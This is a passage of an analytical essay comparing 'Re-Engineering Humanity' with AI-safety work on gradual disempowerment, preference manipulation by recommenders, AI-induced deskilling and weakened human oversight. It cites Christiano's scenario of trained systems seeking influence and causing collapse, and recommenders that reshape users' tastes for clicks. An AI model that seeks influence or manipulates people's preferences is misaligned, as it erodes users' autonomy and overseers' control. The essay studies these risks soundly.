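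Paul Christiano, an AI-alignment researcher, had suggested another slow route in *What failure looks like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He expects machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure. This is dangerous because what people can measure is often a poor substitute for what they want. For example, a company can count the hours customers spend on its app far more easily than it can find out whether they were glad to spend them. Christiano adds that training may also produce systems that try to expand their own influence and could eventually cause a sudden breakdown, a danger that Frischmann and Selinger do not discuss.

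Kasirzadeh gives the general form of such warnings. She contrasts the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event makes it collapse. In her example, set in 2040, criminals break into networked mirrors and refrigerators, fabricated video makes public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Frischmann and Selinger's proposal to leave household devices unconnected by default would remove one of the weak points. But their Experience Machine n.0 is frightening because it works, while Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in social collapse.

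### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome closer to the book's. They call it "gradual disempowerment", the loss of human control over society in small steps as AI replaces people in its institutions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less visibly, because institutions need them. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

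If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. Competition drives the change, because companies and countries that insist on keeping people involved lose ground to those that don't. Governments could tax AI profits and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the extreme case, people would resemble "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

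Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to seize power, and each system may do exactly what its operators ask. It is therefore the best evidence that concern about existential risk extends beyond rebellious machines. It differs somewhat from the danger in the book, because Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people's bargaining power, while Frischmann and Selinger are concerned with people's capacities. A population could lose its influence because nobody needed its work, even if it remained thoughtful and independent, and it could also keep its jobs and votes after it had stopped thinking for itself.

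Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies sliding toward disaster without serious opposition. Both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might slow or reverse the process. People have fought back in the past, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and, more recently, screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals AI now threatens may be better able to organize than earlier workers were. He also expects the outcome to vary by region, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

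Kulveit and colleagues partly answer Jedlička's objection by suggesting that governments with advanced AI may be able to predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička considers this too brief a treatment of conflict, though he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His objection makes a smooth and universal decline less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. It has less force against Frischmann and Selinger, who expect engineered complacency to weaken the urge to resist. Jedlička cites psychological research on how people push back against threats to their freedom, but they can only do so if they notice the threat.

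The complaint that people overlook the engineering of human beings was fairer in 2018, when *Re-Engineering Humanity* appeared, than it is now, because all of these works except Bostrom's early paper came out later. The complaint still has some force. Kulveit and colleagues say that deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel complains that many longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, neglect the goal of keeping humanity human. A category in a database shows that researchers have noticed a risk, but not that many of them work on it.

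### Why control needs capable people

Even someone who cares only about keeping AI under control has a reason to worry about what technology does to people. Somebody has to decide what AI systems should do, notice when they do something else, and stop them. People who defer to machines out of habit are likely to do these jobs badly. In his summary of Russell's book, Robert Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, asks how children who never have to do anything will become informed enough to work out what they want AI to do.

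Institutions can develop the same weakness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a loop in which fading skills increase dependence on AI, and dependence makes skills fade faster. Competition also pushes companies to automate decisions and cut human oversight, even where the consequences are serious. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials reviewing an AI system's decisions may need help from other AI systems.

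The reverse Turing test suits this problem, although Frischmann and Selinger did not design it for that. A reviewer who approves everything an AI system recommends leaves the same record as a machine that always presses "approve." This does not prove that she is careless, since every recommendation may have been sound. But an experimenter could slip in some bad recommendations and see whether she catches them.

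On this view, the two dangers reinforce each other, so it matters less which to put first. But better supervisors could only help so much, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for even alert people to oversee closely. The argument also treats human judgment as a safety device, whereas Frischmann and Selinger value it for its own sake and would want people to have it even if the machines were perfectly safe.

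### If machines shape what people want

This suggests a reply that Frischmann and Selinger could make. Suppose engineers solve the control problem, so that every AI system does what its user wants and shuts down when she tells it to. Her assistant plans her days, and she is happy with the results. But if the assistant has spent years shaping her preferences, her satisfaction is no evidence that she is directing her own life. She could control the assistant and still live under engineered determinism. Frischmann and Selinger do not put this argument to AI-safety researchers in this form, but it can be reconstructed from their claim that Experience Machine n.0 would engineer people's desires as well as satisfy them.

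Some safety writers have reached much the same conclusion. Russell told the World Economic Forum that an AI system can satisfy people's preferences by changing those preferences until they are already satisfied. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues more broadly that AI which does what people intend can still reduce their control over the world. People need to feel in control, but they can keep feeling that way after they have lost control. The paper calls the result "domestication" and classes it as an existential risk.

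Researchers have proposed several ways to stop recommendation systems from manufacturing preferences. One is to limit how far ahead a system plans. In the invented example, the plan to narrow the user's tastes has produced 65 clicks after 250 recommendations, compared with 75 for the other plan, so a system that looked no further ahead would gain nothing by adopting it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes this remedy but suggests that another may be better. That remedy comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which assumes that some influence is unavoidable. Designers would estimate how a system will shift its users' preferences before releasing it, and penalize the shifts they want to prevent.

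Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to keep learning it. He expects such machines to protect autonomy because, in the long run, people do not want to be enfeebled. He told 80,000 Hours that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent at some point stops tying a child's shoelaces. But his machines learn people's preferences mainly from their behavior. Someone who clicks "I agree" a thousand times has revealed very little about her preferences, and a machine that studied people who had already grown dependent might conclude that they were content to be dependent.

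These proposals could reduce the incentive to manipulate people, but none of them settles which changes count as manipulation. A ban on changing preferences would be absurd because, as Russell told the World Economic Forum, even reading the *Financial Times* changes them. Most people think that a university education usually improves a person and that brainwashing does not, but Russell says moral philosophy has no good account of the difference. Frischmann and Selinger's definition of free will suggests that a change is acceptable if the person can still reflect on her preferences and revise them. This may not be enough, because in Russell's hardest case, a user whom social media has turned into a neo-fascist may reflect on his new opinions, endorse them, and conclude that he was deluded before.

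## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

Parts of the dispute depend on facts as well as values. Does technology make people more predictable or less capable, and does the effect last once the technology is gone? Does talk of existential risk draw concern away from present harms? How near is the danger from machines themselves? Researchers have learned a good deal about these questions since *Re-Engineering Humanity* appeared, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

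### Does technology make people more predictable or less capable?

The evidence from the book's period concerns ordinary websites. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, first circulated in 2016, communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network. One clause in its terms of service required users to give up their first-born child, and 98 percent of the participants missed it. This supports Frischmann and Selinger's account of how people click "I agree". The study cannot show whether the same people would have read the terms in a better-designed setting, or whether the habit affects their other decisions.

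Frischmann and Selinger give more space to an experiment that researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published in 2014. The researchers hid some of friends' positive or negative posts from 689,003 users, without telling them, and then examined what those users wrote. The users' posts shifted in the same direction as their feeds, but the effect could be as small as a thousandth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ. The researchers replied that at Facebook's scale even this meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Such a small effect across so many people is a reasonable concern for public health, but it is very weak evidence that a company can program anyone's feelings. Frischmann and Selinger worry mostly about what a more powerful version of the tool could do.

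Selinger also suspected that autocomplete makes its users predictable. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested a similar idea in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favorite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half of the participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from the language model GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers scored how similar the essays on each topic were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

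A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 83.5 percent when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, so the suggestions changed more than the choice of food or festival. The Indian writers moved toward American style more than the Americans moved toward Indian style. The first food the software suggested to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi. Three Indian essays in the AI group named sushi as a favorite, and none in the other group did.

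However, Indian participants used a wider vocabulary with AI, which closed the gap between them and the Americans. The suggestions made their individual essays more varied in wording, even as the essays as a group became more alike. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask anyone to write again after taking the suggestions away, so they measured an effect of using the tool but not whether it lasts.

Experiments like this one assign people a task, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people ask a chatbot to do in daily life. Two of its researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. It rated the risk that users would come away with false beliefs, let the chatbot make their moral judgments, or hand over decisions that depended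 on their values. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

The risks were concentrated in personal matters. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, which the chatbot wrote out in full, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending. Others regretted sending the chatbot's messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

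In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones received a thumbs-up more often than average. This gives some support to Russell's argument about incentives, since a developer who trained a chatbot to win approval could reward it for taking over people's choices. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in only 0.048 percent of conversations, though they could not see what people did after closing the chat. They also do not count every lost skill as disempowerment, and give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. Frischmann and Selinger would ask what else that person had lost along with the skill.

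Researchers have to take the technology away to find out whether people become less capable. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments that did this, with 1,222 participants in total. The researchers gave randomly chosen participants an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5, then removed it without warning and asked everyone to solve three more problems alone.

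| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet this standard by copying its answers. When they screened participants with a test taken before the practice instead, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Former AI users also skipped more problems, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence. In the improved fractions experiment, however, this difference could have been due to chance.

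How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the same experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who were never given AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The final problems also came immediately after the practice, in sessions of about 15 minutes. People who copied answers missed the practice that the others got, so part of the gap may reflect skill they never gained rather than skill they lost.

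The same distinction applies to *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study of programmers learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people with at least a year's experience of Python and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this half scored an average of 4.15 points lower than the others, a difference that Shen and Tamkin put at 17 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI programmers. The assistant did not make participants significantly faster on average.

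Again, results varied widely around the average. Four people handed all the coding to the assistant, finished fastest and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions, fixed their own errors and averaged 65 percent. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86 percent. These groups are too small to prove much, but their results are consistent with the finding about hints. An assistant that explains things may not reduce learning much, even if it also writes the code.

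Shen and Tamkin measured about an hour of learning, but professional skill takes months or years to build. They expect tools that work with less human involvement to have a greater effect. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the comparison group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway, and the researchers eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

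Evidence from doctors covers longer periods and skills they already had. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The clinics used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed.

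A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions changes in the mix of patients and the time of year as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the clinics performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have been busier. The doctors were also still using AI on other days, so the study can suggest that a habit carried over into unassisted work, but not that it would last after doctors stopped using AI.

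Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested that directly and found no lasting change. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed a total of 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 31.9 percent of patients before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, but after they adjusted for differences between patients, the rate afterwards was no better than the rate before. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent.

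The Norwegian study is better evidence about persistence than the Polish one, though three of its less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Allowing for chance, the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp, and the Polish figures are compatible with a fall of as little as 11 percent in the odds of finding an adenoma. A modest loss would fit both results, and so would a difference between doctors who still alternate between working with and without AI and doctors who have stopped using it.

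There is some evidence of lasting loss elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by André Barcaui (2025), who found that undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework remained at a disadvantage. But none of these studies follows a large population for years, which testing the book's claims about humanity would require. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that current measurements are not enough to determine whether AI is eroding skill formation across society. Company records show what people do with AI but not what they can do without it, and experiments measure ability only in narrow settings. She proposes linking the two with users' consent, and varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Such a study could show whether people are gradually losing their capacities, as Frischmann and Selinger fear, or keeping them.

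### Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

Critics of existential-risk research often say that it draws concern away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read none. Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the third experiment, they rated AI's ability to cause each outcome, as well as the outcome's likelihood and impact.

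Headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to think that AI could cause one. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The one partial exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

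The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public care less about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the AI-safety forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating them as showing that the claim about distraction is untrue. People can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time for hearings. To find out whether attention to existential risk displaces other work in these institutions, researchers would have to track which projects foundations fund and which hearings legislatures hold.

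The experiments are even less direct evidence about the book's argument. Frischmann and Selinger complain that people overlook what technology does to human capacities, while the survey mainly covered familiar harms such as bias and job losses. People may keep worrying about those harms after reading about extinction, and still never ask whether wearing activity watches at school is training their children to accept surveillance.

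Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaign groups, later tested which messages would persuade the public to engage with AI policy. They report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They also say that communication centered on extinction has not produced sustained public action. They did not test whether fear of extinction distracts people from other concerns, but their findings count against the idea that the public is too absorbed by extinction to care about anything else. The findings also suggest that someone who wants people to notice the engineering of human beings may do better to describe its effects on their own lives than to attack fears of superintelligence.

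### How near is the danger from machines?

When the book came out in 2018, AI could do very little of the work that people are paid to do. In *Remote Labor Index*, published in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced a way to measure the change. They took real projects that freelancers had completed for pay and gave them to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, while its own earlier model Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

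Forecast timelines have shortened too. On November 25, 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. By this he means, roughly, an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. His forecast is an informed guess, and he leads research at a company that is trying to build such a system. He was not predicting a superintelligence, which would have to go well beyond Minimal AGI.

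Neither figure measures the chance of a takeover. An agent that completes a freelance project perfectly may be doing exactly what its client asked, and a system that matches human thinking might still be easy to switch off. To argue that capable systems would cause a catastrophe, AI-safety writers need further arguments about what such systems would aim for and whether people could stop them. They need less additional argument to make the case for gradual disempowerment, because a rising score on paid work is fairly direct evidence that one of its conditions is being met.

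The figures weaken any argument that depends on superintelligence being remote. In 2018 someone could reasonably say that companies were already shaping human habits while machines with general intelligence were a distant prospect. On Legg's forecast, human-level AI now looks closer than the most extreme outcome in the book, a population of fully programmed people. Frischmann and Selinger can still say that companies are already shaping habits, and they have better evidence for it than in 2018, but they can no longer assume that most of the damage will come before very capable machines arrive.

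### Has anyone run a reverse Turing test?

Nobody appears to have run both steps of the test as the book describes them. Agarwal and colleagues came close to part of the first step. They used a program as the observer, and it was worse at telling Indian writers from American writers when the writers used AI, but both groups were human.

A researcher could convert their experiment into a reverse Turing test by adding a script that accepts every suggestion. An observer reading the typing records would probably not mistake the participants for this script, since the Indian writers accepted on average 25 percent of the suggestions in a task and the Americans 19 percent. The people who asked Liu and colleagues' assistant for each answer and copied it down might be much harder to tell from a script that did the same. That experiment already had most of what a researcher needs to detect a lasting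 change, but it would still need the simple machine, a judgment about what the participants had lost, and another test weeks or months later.
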